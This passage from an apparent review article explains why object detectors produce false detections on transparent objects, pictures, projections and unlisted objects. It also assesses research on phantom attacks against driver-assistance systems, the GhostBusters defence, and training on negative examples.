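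The second step uses the blending rule, which Zhao and colleagues consider valid when refraction is weak. For training, they estimate the background by erasing the object from the photograph with another program. The network must then find values for a and the object that reproduce the original pixel. Many pairs of values can do this. With a background of 80, a pixel of 116 could be an object of 200 at a = 0.3 or an object of 140 at a = 0.6. Zhao and colleagues therefore also train the network to produce objects whose brightness varies smoothly, which makes it less likely to copy the background's texture into them.

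Repainting helped all five depth models tested. The average error in surface direction fell by between 4 and 11 degrees, for example from 30.0 to 19.7 degrees for a model called MoGe2. Results for 3D reconstruction varied more. On a score out of 100, DUSt3R improved from 77.4 to 88.7, while MapAnything only went from 21.9 to 22.6. When the program skipped the steps that estimate opacity and surface direction, MoGe2's error rose to 63.2 degrees, more than double its error without repainting.

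Zhao and colleagues did not test a detector, and their method would be less suitable for one. The method has to find a transparent object before repainting it, so any object it misses stays transparent. If it marks a shadow as glass, it could paint a solid object where there is none and cause a new false detection. The depth and shape scores would not reveal this error, because they cover only pixels that belong to transparent objects.

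The first step is also less reliable on unfamiliar data. Its mean IoU was 92% on the ClearGrasp images but 58% on TROS, which it was not trained on. On Trans10K-v2 it scored 87%, and the best earlier model scored 77%. That comparison may be unfair, because the program's first step appears to mark all transparent objects as one category, while *Segmenting Transparent Object in the Wild with Transformer* (2021), which introduced Trans10K-v2, divides them into 11.

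### The same object in a different material

Opaque objects can also have misleading surfaces. In *3DB*, Leclerc, Salman and colleagues (2021) rendered household objects such as mugs, helmets and bananas with the skins of seven animals, including zebras, crocodiles and elephants. They tested ResNet-18, an image classifier, on objects it had recognised with their normal surface. The skins reduced its accuracy by 90% to 95%, and its answers usually matched the skin better than the object. Unlike restyling the COCO images, rendering changes the surface without blurring the outline or disturbing the background.

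An animal skin is an extreme choice, however, because it is strong evidence for a different class. Wood is also an unusual surface for a mug, but it points less clearly to another class. The pitcher was a partial exception even with animal skins, because the classifier most often called it a vase. Leclerc and colleagues suggest that vases in the training photographs have such varied surfaces that the classifier had to learn their shape.

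An object's contents can also affect how a classifier labels it. Leclerc and colleagues filled a rendered mug with different mixtures of water, milk and coffee, and viewed it from angles that showed the inside. The classifier gave the same answer for every mixture from only 21% of these viewpoints. The contents of a glass mug are visible from almost any side, so they might affect its label even more often, though nobody tested this.

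Leclerc and colleagues also recreated some rendered scenes with real objects. In 85% of cases, the classifier was either right on both the rendering and the photograph or wrong on both. Agreement tended to be lower for metal objects such as a hammer and a drill, so rendered tests may be least reliable for shiny materials, probably including glass.

*ImageNet-D* (Zhang, Pan and colleagues, 2024) instead used an image generator to make pictures of objects in 32 materials, with prompts such as "a backpack made of leather". In the published results, ResNet-101 classified 68% of ordinary ImageNet photographs correctly but only 13% of the pictures with changed materials, and the accuracy of one version of CLIP fell from 68% to 29%.

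Most of this drop comes from keeping only the pictures that four other models had all misclassified. Before this selection, a larger version of CLIP was right on 94% of the pictures with changed materials, compared with 75% on ImageNet. The 94% may be too favourable, because image generators tend to draw typical, clearly visible objects and may not always apply the requested material. Still, it suggests that an unusual material alone seldom confuses a strong classifier, unless the material is typical of another class, as an animal skin is.

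Neither study reports results for detectors, although the 3DB software can test them. *LLMDet* (2025) gives detector scores on COCO-O, which shows COCO classes in unusual forms. One group, "Handmake", presumably contains handmade versions of the objects. Grounding DINO scored 30.2 AP on this group, compared with 44.8 on photographs taken in bad weather and 43.1 on paintings. Handmade objects often differ from the originals in shape as well as material, so the lower score is only weak evidence that material matters.

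*Can We Challenge Open-Vocabulary Object Detectors with Generated Content in Street Scenes?* (2025) used an image generator to add objects to photographs of roads. It found that Grounding DINO's misses depended more on an object's position in the scene than on what the object was. The same method could provide a cleaner test of materials, but it would have to change an object's surface without moving the object.

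### A glass horse

None of these studies tested a detector on a transparent copy of a listed object, such as a glass horse or a clear mannequin, so the evidence on cues is the only basis for inferring how a detector would respond.

A glass horse against a plain wall keeps its outline and the shapes of its ears and legs. Since ResNet-50 depends heavily on local shape, a detector with a similar backbone could well report a horse. In front of a striped curtain, the stripes would show through the body and break up the outline, so the detector seems more likely to miss the horse. Highlights on the glass might also lead it to report a "vase" or "wine glass", which are both COCO classes.

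A transparent mannequin in a shop would probably be easier to mistake for a person, because it usually wears clothes. A jacket has an ordinary texture and a solid outline, and people wear jackets in many training photographs. A transparent head and hands would remove some of the evidence for "person", but detectors often have to recognise people whose head or hands are out of view.

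## Can a detector tell a real object from a picture, projection or model of it?

A life-size photograph of a pedestrian, viewed straight on, can give a camera nearly the same pixels as the pedestrian. A detector that works from one image has no basis for treating the two differently. Most depictions are less exact, and the rest of the image often contains clues, such as the frame around a poster. Whether a detector uses these clues depends on its training labels, which often teach it to ignore them.

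### What a single image leaves out

An image records the direction light comes from but not the distance. A man who is 1.7 metres tall and 20 metres away appears as tall in the image as an 8.5-centimetre figurine one metre away, because height divided by distance is 0.085 for both. The surroundings, such as a hand holding the figurine, may show which it is.

A flat picture can also imitate an upright object from one viewpoint. Suppose a car's camera is 1.5 metres above the road and a child 1.2 metres tall stands 10 metres ahead. A line from the camera through the top of the child's head drops 0.3 metres in the first 10 metres, so it reaches the road 50 metres ahead. A picture stretched along the road from 10 to 50 metres ahead could therefore match the child's outline exactly.

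The picture no longer matches a real child once the car moves. After 5 metres, the feet in the picture are 5 metres away instead of 10 and look twice as wide. The head is 45 metres away instead of 50 and looks only 11% wider, whereas a real child's head would also look twice as wide. This difference in how near and far points change as the camera moves is called motion parallax. Measuring it takes at least two images, but standard detectors such as Faster R-CNN and YOLO26 process each image separately.

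Other clues are visible in a single image. Bricks may show through a projected figure, the light on a poster may not match the light in the street, and a pedestrian halfway up a building is in an unlikely place. A detector can learn to use such clues, but training only rewards it for matching the labelled classes and boxes. If annotators label people on posters as "person", training will penalise a detector that rejects them because of the poster's frame.

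### Who decides whether a poster is a person

PASCAL VOC annotators were instructed to label objects in pictures, posters and signs if they were photorealistic, but not if they were cartoons or symbols. They were also instructed to label objects in mirrors. A detector trained on VOC that reports a person in an advertisement is therefore following its training labels.

Open Images includes more depictions, but its annotators marked each one as a depiction in addition to giving it a box with the ordinary class name. *The Open Images Dataset V4* (2018) defines a depiction as something "such as a cartoon, drawing, or statue". Depictions make up 5.45% of the training boxes, or about 800,000.

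Open Images' guide to its data files, *Subset with Bounding Boxes (600 classes), Object Segmentations, Visual Relationships*, calls this flag IsDepiction. It is 1 for a depiction, 0 for a real object and −1 if unknown. The guide describes a depiction as "not a real physical instance" of the object. This leaves toys unclear, since a toy car is a physical object but not a real car.

The same photographs can produce detectors with opposite behaviour, depending on whether developers use the flag. If the training software ignores the flag and reads only the class names, the detector will learn that a cartoon dog is a dog. If developers delete the flagged boxes, the cartoon becomes background and the detector learns to reject it.

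*Microsoft COCO* (Lin, Maire and colleagues, 2014) describes how workers labelled the images but gives no rule for drawings, toys, statues or posters, so labelling these depended more on individual workers' judgement. Eight workers looked for the classes present in each image, and a class counted as present if any one of them marked it. If each worker independently had a 20% chance of counting a poster of someone as a person, the chance that at least one of the eight would do so is 1 − 0.8⁸, or 83%. A worker who outlined the objects in a later step could still reject the poster.

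COCO distinguishes one toy from the real animal, with separate classes for "bear" and "teddy bear". Toy cars and dolls were among the 272 candidate classes but did not make the final list. A toy car in a COCO photograph is therefore either a "car" or background, depending on who labelled it. A detector that learned from such labels to call a toy car a car is working as trained.

Later checks have found the expected inconsistencies in COCO's labels. *TIDE* examined the most confident errors of a Mask R-CNN on COCO and found that some came from questionable labels, such as action figures not labelled as people. *RePOPE* (2025) rechecked 500 COCO images used in POPE, a test of whether models report absent objects. Where the COCO labels implied that an object was present, they were wrong in 9.3% of cases and the answer was unclear in another 13.8%. The paper suggests that annotators defined some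 objects differently. These figures cover all labelling problems, of which depictions may be only a small part.

One remedy is to write the missing annotation rules. Ma, Ushiku and Sagara (2022) wrote guidelines for ten categories when they relabelled parts of COCO and Open Images. CVAT, which makes annotation software, advises developers to state how annotators should treat people and objects shown on billboards, posters, screens and packaging. Its default is to leave them unlabelled unless the project needs them, for example to detect advertisements.

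Another remedy is to record disagreement between annotators. Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026), in *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, relabelled COCO's validation images and three other datasets, and had at least 11 people choose a class for each object. If six of 11 people call a statue a person, its label is 0.55 "person", which researchers can compare with a detector's confidence.

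This does not fully solve the problem with depictions. The annotators chose between class names and "can't solve", so all 11 might label a clear poster of a woman "person" without anyone recording that it is a poster. Penquitt and colleagues also found that annotators tended to confirm a suggested class in some datasets, including VOC, and partly corrected for this. The same tendency could lead an unsure annotator to accept "person" as the label for a mannequin.

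Some uses require detectors to find depicted objects. *Poses of People in Art* (2023) gives annotators rules for drawing boxes around human figures in artworks. *Detecting People in Artwork with CNNs* (2016) tested detectors on pictures with 1,088 clearly labelled people and counted a box around a painted person as correct. The false detections included painted animals, which also have faces and bodies.

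### Braking for a projected pedestrian

A car's driver-assistance system can act on a picture or projection of an object before the driver can judge it. *Phantom of the ADAS* (Nassi et al., 2020) tested this on Tesla's Model X, which can brake and steer, and on the Mobileye 630, which warns the driver. The paper calls an image from a projector or screen a "phantom" if a system treats it as a real object.

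In one test, the team projected a pedestrian onto a closed road and drove a Model X towards it with cruise control set to 18 miles per hour. The car showed a pedestrian on its dashboard and braked to 14 miles per hour.

The team also measured how long a phantom had to be visible for the car to detect it. They projected stop signs onto a white screen two metres in front of the car for between one video frame (about 0.04 seconds) and one second. The car detected every sign visible for more than about 0.4 seconds. In another test, a television by the car's route played an ordinary advertisement in which a stop sign appeared for half a second, and the Model X stopped in the middle of the road. The Mobileye 630 issued false notifications for phantom signs in an advertisement and for a projected sign.

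These demonstrations took place on closed roads with systems from 2020 or earlier, so they don't show how often cars brake for advertisements in traffic or how current cars would react. The researchers had also changed the Tesla's internal settings to switch on an experimental feature for recognising stop signs, so the stop-sign results may not apply to the cars customers were driving at the time. Tesla declined to comment on the car's behaviour after that change for the same reason.

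Mobileye said there was no flaw, because its system had found an image of a street sign and that was good enough. This defence is reasonable for the sign detector, which may have been trained to find anything that looks like a sign, but weaker for the whole product. A driver needs to know which signs apply to the road, so some part of the system has to work that out.

Nassi's team blame training data that contain only real objects and no projections labelled as fake. They also show Faster R-CNN detecting people in advertisements as pedestrians. Their explanation is plausible, but the labelling rules for VOC and Open Images suggest another. Both datasets contain depictions, and annotators gave them the same class names as real objects, so training on those labels teaches a detector to ignore the difference. Without the carmakers' data and labelling rules, it is impossible to tell which explanation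 fits their systems.

### A separate check for fake signs

Nassi and colleagues propose a check called GhostBusters, which runs after a detector has found a road sign. The team compared hundreds of phantoms with real objects and listed seven possible giveaways: size, viewing angle, focus, context, surface, lighting and depth. GhostBusters uses the last four and has a small network for each:

- The context network receives the area around the sign, with the sign itself removed, and judges whether a sign belongs there.
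- The surface network receives the cropped sign in colour and looks for unrealistic surfaces such as leaves or bricks.
- The light network receives only the brightness of each pixel, since a projected sign usually gives off more light than a real sign reflects.
- The depth network receives the apparent movement of each part of the image between video frames, which depends on distance when the car is moving.

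A fifth network combines the internal outputs of these four and decides whether the sign is real.

The training data had to include fakes, so the researchers filmed real signs while driving through a city at night, then filmed signs they had projected onto nine surfaces. These recordings provided 20,432 images. They trained the context network on another 20,658 images of roads, some with a sign in the centre, after blanking out the centre of each image. They suggest that anyone repeating the work fix the projector to the roof of the car, which would keep the fakes in the same part of the picture and make them easier to label.

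On 5,108 test images, GhostBusters caught 99.4% of the phantoms at a threshold where it rejected no real signs. A single network trained for the same task caught 97.6%. Adding GhostBusters to seven sign detectors cut the average rate at which phantom signs fooled them from about 90% to below 1%. It takes about 1.2 milliseconds per sign, which is fast enough for a car.

The test found no rejected real signs, but this does not rule out such errors on the road. Even if all 5,108 test images had shown real signs, zero rejections would be compatible with a true error rate of up to about 1 in 1,700. The researchers also set the threshold to produce zero rejections. A car that passes many thousands of signs could still ignore a few real ones, and ignoring a real stop sign may be worse than stopping for a fake one.

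The test provides little evidence about other kinds of fake, because its images came from the same recordings as the training images, and all the fakes were projections filmed at night. A stop sign printed on a poster reflects ordinary daylight, has a smooth surface and is about as flat as a real sign, so the context network might be the only one that could tell it from a real sign. The test also covered only road signs, not projected pedestrians.

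Nassi's team chose separate networks partly to deal with new fakes. They argue that a single network would rely mostly on brightness and fail when that clue changed. Against eight kinds of adversarial attack, the combined check was on average more than 50% more accurate than the individual networks. This supports combining several clues, but the test did not cover posters, screens or statues, which need not be optimised against the check.

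### Photographs of vehicles on the road

*Invisible Triggers, Visible Threats!* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2025) showed that specially designed posters on a road can make camera-based detectors report vehicles that are not there. Its control experiment is more useful here because it measured the error rate for ordinary photographs of vehicles.

The detectors in this study estimate where objects are in three dimensions from the images of six cameras around a car. Wang and colleagues took 1,000 street scenes and digitally placed a picture measuring 2 by 4 metres flat on the road, 7 to 10 metres in front of or behind the car. They did this twice per scene. The table gives the percentage of these 2,000 attempts in which the detector reported an object within a set distance of the picture's centre:

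| Detector (backbone) | No picture, within 2 m | Random pattern, within 2 m | Vehicle photograph, within 2 m | Vehicle photograph, within 0.5 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEVDet (ResNet-50) | 1.5 | 8.0 | 30.4 | 6.3 |
| BEVDet (Swin) | 1.2 | 1.7 | 25.7 | 4.9 |
| BEVDet4D (ResNet-50) | 1.2 | 3.4 | 45.1 | 14.9 |
| BEVDet4D (Swin) | 1.2 | 1.4 | 23.4 | 7.3 |
| BEVFormer (ResNet-50) | 1.4 | 1.4 | 6.3 | 0.7 |
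| BEVFormer (Swin) | 1.5 | 1.5 | 20.9 | 4.3 |

The photographs caused far more false detections than random patterns did, so the likeness to a vehicle matters, not just the presence of something on the road. The rate of false detections also varied widely, even between versions of the same detector. BEVFormer had the lowest rate with a ResNet-50 backbone, and BEVDet4D had the highest with the same backbone.

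BEVDet4D also takes in an earlier set of images, so it could in principle use motion parallax to detect that a picture is flat. Overall, it did no better than BEVDet, which uses only the current images. This is unsurprising if neither detector was trained to reject pictures of vehicles.

These rates would probably be lower in a working car. Wang and colleagues counted boxes with a confidence as low as 0.1, and a single false box matters less than one that persists while the car approaches. But a photograph lying on the road looks squashed from a car. An upright picture, such as an advertisement on the back of a van, would look more realistic and might cause more errors.

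There is less evidence on other depictions. *Enhancing Border Security and Countering Terrorism Through Computer Vision* (2023) describes a surveillance system that extracts faces from video and checks them against databases. In its tests, the only false detections were faces printed on people's clothes, which the system would then have looked up as if they were suspects. The paper gives no error rate, and *Natural Adversarial Objects* can't be used to measure one because Lau and colleagues had annotators remove depictions from the collection.

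### What depth sensors and extra cameras add

Two cameras side by side can measure distance, because a near object shifts more between their images than a far one:

shift in pixels = focal length × distance between cameras / distance to object

With a focal length of 1,000 pixels and cameras 0.3 metres apart, an object 20 metres away shifts by 15 pixels between the two images. The front and back of a real person might be 0.3 metres apart, and at that distance their shifts differ by only about 0.2 pixels. It would therefore be hard to tell from the images that a printed person is flat, but they could show that the person is at the same distance as the surrounding billboard. A real person in front of a wall 25 metres away would stand out, because the wall shifts by only 12 pixels.

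Extra cameras help in this way only if their views overlap. The six cameras in the experiment with vehicle photographs mostly point in different directions, so they cover the whole street but add little information about depth.

Lidar measures distance directly with laser pulses, so it would measure the distance to the road surface under a picture lying on the road, or to a wall painted to look like an open road. For a system that relies only on cameras, the painted wall is more dangerous than the picture, because the system is likely to miss a real obstacle rather than detect one that isn't there.

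A depth sensor only helps if the system acts on what it measures. The Model X braked for the projected pedestrian even though the projection had no depth and the car had forward-facing radar and ultrasonic sensors. Nassi's team conclude that such systems rely on the camera when the sensors disagree, because failing to detect a real pedestrian could be fatal.

To see why designers might choose this, suppose the camera misses 1% of pedestrians and the radar independently misses 10%. If the car brakes only when both detect someone, it misses about 11% of pedestrians. If it brakes when either does, it misses 0.1%, but it also brakes for every phantom that fools the camera. A check such as GhostBusters avoids part of this trade-off by looking for evidence that an object is fake, instead of rejecting everything that a second sensor fails to confirm.

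Depth sensors are much less useful against solid replicas. A statue or an inflatable decoy has roughly the right shape and size, so it passes any test for flatness. Some replicas are designed to look real to several kinds of sensor. SAE International's *Active Safety Pedestrian Test Mannequin Recommendation* (2023) specifies an adult and a child mannequin that should look like real pedestrians to cameras, lidar and radar, so that engineers can test automatic braking without endangering anyone. To pass, a car must brake for the mannequin even if its software classifies the mannequin as fake.

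## Does training on real negative examples reduce false detections?

A detector that labels a shark as an aeroplane was probably trained on few or no images of sharks. One remedy is to add photographs of sharks and other objects it isn't meant to detect, and train it to report nothing for them. No developer can photograph every possible object, so this works well only if the detector also learns to reject objects that are not in the added photographs.

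### Outlier exposure in classifiers

The idea comes from work on image classifiers. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, took classifiers that had already learned their classes and trained them further on two kinds of image at once: the ordinary training images and a large collection of unrelated photographs. The classifiers had no output for "none of these", so the training taught them to spread their confidence evenly over all classes for the unrelated photographs. It minimised this sum:

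loss = −log f_y(x) + λ × H(x′)

Here f_y(x) is the confidence in the correct class y for an ordinary image x, and H(x′) is the average of −log f_c(x′) over all classes c for an unrelated image x′. H is smallest when every class gets the same confidence. With ten classes, H is 2.30 if each gets 0.1, and 4.15 if one gets 0.91 and the others get 0.01. The weight λ controls how much the unrelated photographs count. Hendrycks and colleagues set it to 0.5 for images so that accuracy on familiar images would hardly change.

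They then tested whether the classifiers could use their confidence to flag unfamiliar images from other datasets. The table shows the percentage of familiar images that a classifier wrongly flagged when its threshold was set to catch 95% of the unfamiliar ones:

| Familiar images | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 6.3 | 0.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 34.9 | 9.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | 62.7 | 38.5 |
| Tiny ImageNet (200 classes) | 66.3 | 14.0 |
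| Places365 (scenes) | 63.5 | 28.2 |

The collections of unrelated images used for training did not include the test images. But one collection held up to 80 million pictures from the web, so it probably included many of the same kinds of things as the test images. The house-number classifier is better evidence that this training helps with new kinds of images. Its unrelated training images were natural photographs, yet it also became better at flagging emojis and letters of the alphabet.

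However, the negatives have to be varied. When Hendrycks and colleagues used images distorted with noise instead, the classifier quickly memorised the noise pattern and became no better at flagging other unfamiliar images. Hein and colleagues got a similar result when they trained a classifier on pure noise.

*Local Background Features Matter in Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) uses the backgrounds of a classifier's own training images instead of collecting unrelated photographs. The features of these backgrounds resemble those of unfamiliar images. Detectors already train on the backgrounds of their images and still make confident mistakes, so this method probably helps them less than it helps classifiers.

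### Adding empty images

A negative example for a detector is an image with no boxes, so training treats the whole image as background. Developers call these background images, although they may contain many objects outside the detector's list of classes.

An early example is *Incorporating Negative Sample Training for Ship Detection Based on Deep Learning* (2019), which describes training Faster R-CNN on images of only land, with blank label files, so that it would not report ships there. This removed the need for a separate program to divide land from sea.

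Adding images without objects to the training set has no effect if the training software skips them. *Development of Real-time ADAS Object Detector for Deployment on CPU* (2018) describes a pedestrian detector whose developers wanted to use such images. They first had to change the software for SSD, a one-stage detector, because it computed no loss for images without objects.

There is no agreement on how many empty images to add. Ultralytics' *Tips for Best YOLOv5 Training Results*, a guide from the company behind several YOLO versions, recommends that they make up about 0% to 10% of the training set and notes that COCO has about 1%. It gives no experiment to support the range. *Detection and Pose Estimation of flat, Texture-less Industry Objects on HoloLens* (2024) used a far higher share for an augmented-reality headset system, with 30,425 empty images and 28,401 containing objects. The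 paper credits the empty images with greatly reducing false detections, which distract users when they appear in the headset.

A shortage of background images can go unnoticed during development. In the forum thread *YOLO hand gesture model*, a developer describes training four YOLO models to recognise hand signals for controlling a robot. The developer included only a few background images. The models scored about 0.99 mAP, but in real use they sometimes reported a gesture in a background scene. One reply recommended adding images of arms without gestures, partly visible hands, tools and shadows. This is one person's experience, and nobody in the thread reports whether the advice worked.

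### How many empty images are best?

Grimmer, Wenger and colleagues (2025) ran one of the few controlled tests in *A geometric and deep learning reproducible pipeline for monitoring floating anthropogenic debris*. They trained detectors to find litter, natural debris and boats on a river near Strasbourg, using images from two cameras on the bank. Before the test, they kept near-identical frames of the same scene from being split between the training and test sets. This alone lowered one detector's mAP from 93.9 to 48.8 (at an IoU threshold of 0.5), so the first score had mostly measured how well the detector recognised scenes from training.

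They then made empty pictures of the river 0%, 10%, 20%, 30% or 40% of the training images. Both detectors did best at 20%:

| Detector | Empty images | Precision | Recall | mAP (IoU 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8-n | None | 0.55 | 0.51 | 48.8 |
| YOLOv8-n | 20% | 0.70 | 0.58 | 61.8 |
| YOLOv11-m | None | 0.49 | 0.53 | 53.6 |
| YOLOv11-m | 20% | 0.70 | 0.63 | 64.8 |

The improvement is convincing because precision rose even though the test became harder. Grimmer and colleagues also added empty pictures to the test set (148 at the 20% level), and each gave the detector another chance to make a false detection.

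The same change makes the results above 20% hard to interpret. False detections increased again at 30% and 40%, which Grimmer and colleagues take as a sign that the benefit eventually reverses. But the test set had 393 empty pictures at 40%, more than two and a half times as many as at 20%, so an equally good detector would have made more false detections. Recall also fell, which could mean the detector got worse, but the extra empty pictures could also have lowered it indirectly. They contain no objects to miss, but YOLO software usually reports recall at the confidence threshold that best balances it against precision, and more false detections can raise that threshold and so lower the reported recall.

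The overall scores also don't show a loss in detecting natural debris. With 20% empty images, YOLOv11-m found 77% of the litter, up from 70%, but only 48% of the natural debris, down from 60%.

A small test on aerial photographs had the opposite result. Demidov, AlMarri and Grandhe (2022), in *Object Detection in Aerial Imagery*, cut large photographs into squares, most of which contained no labelled object. They trained a YOLOv5 model on the 16,384 squares with objects, alone or with empty squares added:

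| Empty squares added | mAP |
|---|---|
| 0 | 38.1 |
| 1,634 | 34.5 |
| 67,703 | 33.1 |

Adding the first 1,634 empty squares apparently lowered mAP by 3.6 points, while adding another 66,000 lowered it by only 1.3 more. If the empty squares themselves caused the loss, the larger number should have lowered mAP much more. The models trained for only five epochs (passes through the training images), so chance may explain part of the difference. The first model may also have had an easier test, if Demidov and colleagues left the empty squares out of its test images too. They measured only mAP, so the experiment doesn't show how many false detections the empty squares prevented. An older test, *False Detection (Positives and Negatives) in Object Detection* (2020), found slight improvements from adding images without the target classes.

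These experiments changed several things at once. *What Frame-Level Labels Can and Cannot Do for Small-UAV Point Detection* (2026), a paper on small drones in thermal video, describes a more controlled way to compare sets of negatives. It keeps the hardest 25%, 50%, 75% or all of 15,596 frames without a drone, and repeats frames so that every training list has the same length. A random half serves as a control, and extra training runs for two of the settings show how much results vary by chance.

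Empty images from the place where a detector will work therefore seem worth adding, but there is no good evidence for 10%, 20% or any other share as a general rule. The river test also provides little evidence about sharks and zebras, because its empty pictures showed the same stretch of water the detector would monitor, and a familiar background is easier to reject than an unfamiliar object.

### Training on lookalikes

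Wu and colleagues tested whether training a detector on negative examples reduces its false detections on other unlisted objects. They used near negatives, which resemble a listed class without belonging to it.

They asked a language model to suggest categories that resemble each listed class. Similar classes, such as cats and dogs, could share suggestions. They then took photographs of the suggested categories from Caltech 256, a dataset that mostly shows one object per picture. They ran YOLOE, an open-vocabulary detector, on these photographs with the listed class names as prompts, and discarded any in which it reported a listed object with a confidence of at least 0.25. This left about 2,000 photographs.

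Because of this check, the software discards some especially useful negatives, such as a photograph of a fox that YOLOE mistakes for a dog. Wu and colleagues used the same software to build their test images, so the test may also leave out some of the most confusing lookalikes.

The next step was to train existing detectors for another 20 epochs on their original images and the near negatives together, with a classification loss similar to the one in outlier exposure:

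loss = loss on original images + λ × loss on near negatives

A detector can report no objects, so the training treats every object in the near negatives as background instead of spreading confidence over the classes. The training doesn't change the detector's architecture, so the detector runs as fast as before.

The two test sets each have 1,000 photographs from Open Images. The "near" set shows objects that resemble listed classes, and the "far" set shows other objects or scenes with no recognisable object. According to Wu and colleagues, none of the test categories appeared among the training negatives. Neither set should contain a listed object, so every box is a false detection. The table gives the number of boxes with a confidence of at least 0.25:

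| Detector | Original training data | Near: before → after | Far: before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv10 | BDD100k (driving) | 701 → 133 (−81%) | 666 → 85 (−87%) |
| YOLOv10 | PASCAL VOC | 946 → 326 (−66%) | 440 → 131 (−70%) |
| Faster R-CNN | BDD100k | 2,576 → 394 (−85%) | 1,634 → 242 (−85%) |
| Faster R-CNN | PASCAL VOC | 2,150 → 1,201 (−44%) | 1,335 → 596 (−55%) |
| RT-DETR | BDD100k | 3,145 → 967 (−69%) | 1,220 → 426 (−65%) |
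| RT-DETR | PASCAL VOC | 2,311 → 964 (−58%) | 1,589 → 966 (−39%) |

False detections fell in all twelve comparisons, by 39% to 87%. The abstract reports a 91% reduction for YOLOv10 on driving data, but that figure includes a separate filter that checks each box after detection. Training alone removed 84% of the boxes in the near and far sets combined. With the filter added, 80 boxes remained in the near set and 47 in the far set. For the YOLOv10 model trained on VOC, training and the filter together left 134 near and 60 far boxes.

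False detections fell mostly in the first epoch, then settled at about a fifth of their original level on driving data. Wu and colleagues tracked the counts on the test images during training and chose a version of the detector that balanced them against accuracy. The reported figures may therefore be slightly too good, though probably not by much, since the counts were fairly stable by then.

The Faster R-CNN results also involved two other changes. Mistakes on near negatives counted ten times as much as mistakes on ordinary images, and the detector discarded every box that scored highest as background. If the "before" counts were made without the discarding rule, it may account for part of the reduction.

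Near negatives helped every detector more when it was trained on driving data than when it was trained on VOC, perhaps partly because of the style of the photographs. The driving detectors learned from images taken by cameras mounted in cars, while the near negatives and the test images are ordinary photographs, many of a single object. A driving detector could avoid many false boxes by learning to report nothing in pictures that don't look like a street, without learning much about the objects in them. This shortcut would be less useful to the VOC detectors because VOC also consists of ordinary photographs. The smaller reductions on VOC may therefore be a better guide to what detectors learn about objects from near negatives. Testing the driving detectors on unlisted objects in street scenes would show whether they use the shortcut.

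Wu and colleagues' article on the experiment is scheduled to appear in *IEEE Transactions on Pattern Analysis and Machine Intelligence*, according to its university record. No independent group appears to have repeated the experiment yet.

### Correcting one known mistake

Developers often discover a specific mistake only after a detector is in use. For example, detectors trained on BDD100k tend to report horses as pedestrians. Once developers know about the mistake, they can train the detector on the category that causes it.

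Wu and colleagues collected about 1,000 photographs each of horses, monkeys and cattle, and used 100 of each for training and the rest for testing. False pedestrian detections in the horse photographs fell from over 1,000 to about 300, and the results for monkeys and cattle were similar. Errors on the training photographs almost disappeared, but errors on the test photographs stopped falling after about 15 epochs, so the detector had partly memorised the training photographs.

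A second test varied the number of horse photographs used for training and counted false detections on 1,500 others. False detections fell by more than 60% with 64 photographs and by more than 80% with 200. Photographs beyond 200 made little difference.

A few hundred photographs were enough to remove most of a known error. But the training and test photographs both came from Open Images, and a horse seen from a moving car may look quite different. The test also doesn't show whether the detector still finds people near horses. None of the horse photographs was supposed to contain a person, so the detector might learn to report nothing whenever a horse is in view. Before using such a detector in a car, developers should test it on riders and on people leading horses.

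### Do the negatives have to be lookalikes?

Wu and colleagues also compared ways of choosing the negatives for YOLOv10 on driving data. They used CLIP to measure how similar each candidate category was to each listed class, once from the category names and once from pictures. They trained on either the three closest or the three most distant categories per class, with 500 negative photographs in every case. To save time, they combined these with only the 2,000 driving images on which the original detector had made the most errors.

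| Choice of negatives | Near boxes | Far boxes | mAP on driving images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original detector) | 770 | 574 | 26.3 |
| Suggested by a language model | 219 | 93 | 25.1 |
| Closest names | 143 | 60 | 24.6 |
| Most distant names | 226 | 108 | 25.2 |
| Closest pictures | 233 | 89 | 25.0 |
| Most distant pictures | 239 | 132 | 25.3 |

(The counts for the original detector differ somewhat from those in the main experiment.)

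Wu and colleagues conclude that closer negatives remove more false detections but reduce accuracy slightly more. This is true of the categories with the closest names, but when they measured similarity from pictures, the closest and most distant categories left almost the same number of near boxes (233 and 239).

Having some negatives mattered much more than having the closest ones. Training on even the most distant negatives removed about 70% of the near boxes and around 80% of the far ones. Hendrycks and colleagues also found that real, varied images work well as negatives for classifiers and need not be especially close to the familiar classes.

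None of the settings used empty street scenes as negatives, so the comparison can't show whether near negatives are better than the ordinary background images developers already use. Training for the same number of epochs without negatives would be another useful control, since further training alone can change a detector's confidence.

### A better boundary or just lower scores?

The number of false detections at a fixed threshold can fall even if the detector gets no better at telling listed objects from unlisted ones. Suppose the extra training multiplied every confidence score by 0.6. A false box with a score of 0.40 would drop to 0.24 and disappear at a threshold of 0.25, but so would a correct box with the same score. Raising the original detector's threshold to about 0.42 would remove the same boxes without extra training.

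This would not change the detector's mAP, because the boxes would stay in the same order. The two main results for YOLOv10, far fewer boxes at a confidence threshold of 0.25 and almost the same mAP, could therefore occur if the training only lowered the detector's confidence scores. So could the fall in average confidence on near images after this training.

Comparing the detectors at equal recall would distinguish the two explanations. This means setting each detector's threshold so that both find the same share of listed objects on ordinary images, say 70%, then counting the boxes each reports on the unfamiliar images. For example, the original detector might reach 70% recall at a threshold of 0.25 and the retrained one at 0.17. If the retrained detector still reported far fewer false boxes, it would have learned a better boundary. If the two counts were about equal, the training would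 only have rescaled the scores.

Wu and colleagues did not publish such a comparison, but they report that recall on small and heavily overlapped objects in ordinary images hardly changed. If they measured recall at a threshold of 0.25, this would support the explanation that the detector learned a better boundary, because lower scores would have pushed many correct boxes below that threshold. The evidence would be much weaker if the software chose a new threshold for each version of the detector. Wu and colleagues also point out that the original detector already did badly on these objects, so recall had little room to fall.

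The 2018 pedestrian detector provides more direct evidence. Its developers ran a trained detector on frames without pedestrians. If it reported a pedestrian with a confidence above 0.3, they used the frame as a negative. *Development of Real-time ADAS Object Detector for Deployment on CPU* reports that, with a modified form of training, the detector found more pedestrians than before at the same rate of false detections, one per ten images. Negatives can therefore improve the boundary itself between pedestrians and other things. However, these negatives were mistakes the detector had already made on similar frames, so the result doesn't show that the improvement extends to new kinds of object. The developers also suspected that such frames could make a network good at filtering out false detections but worse at finding pedestrians.

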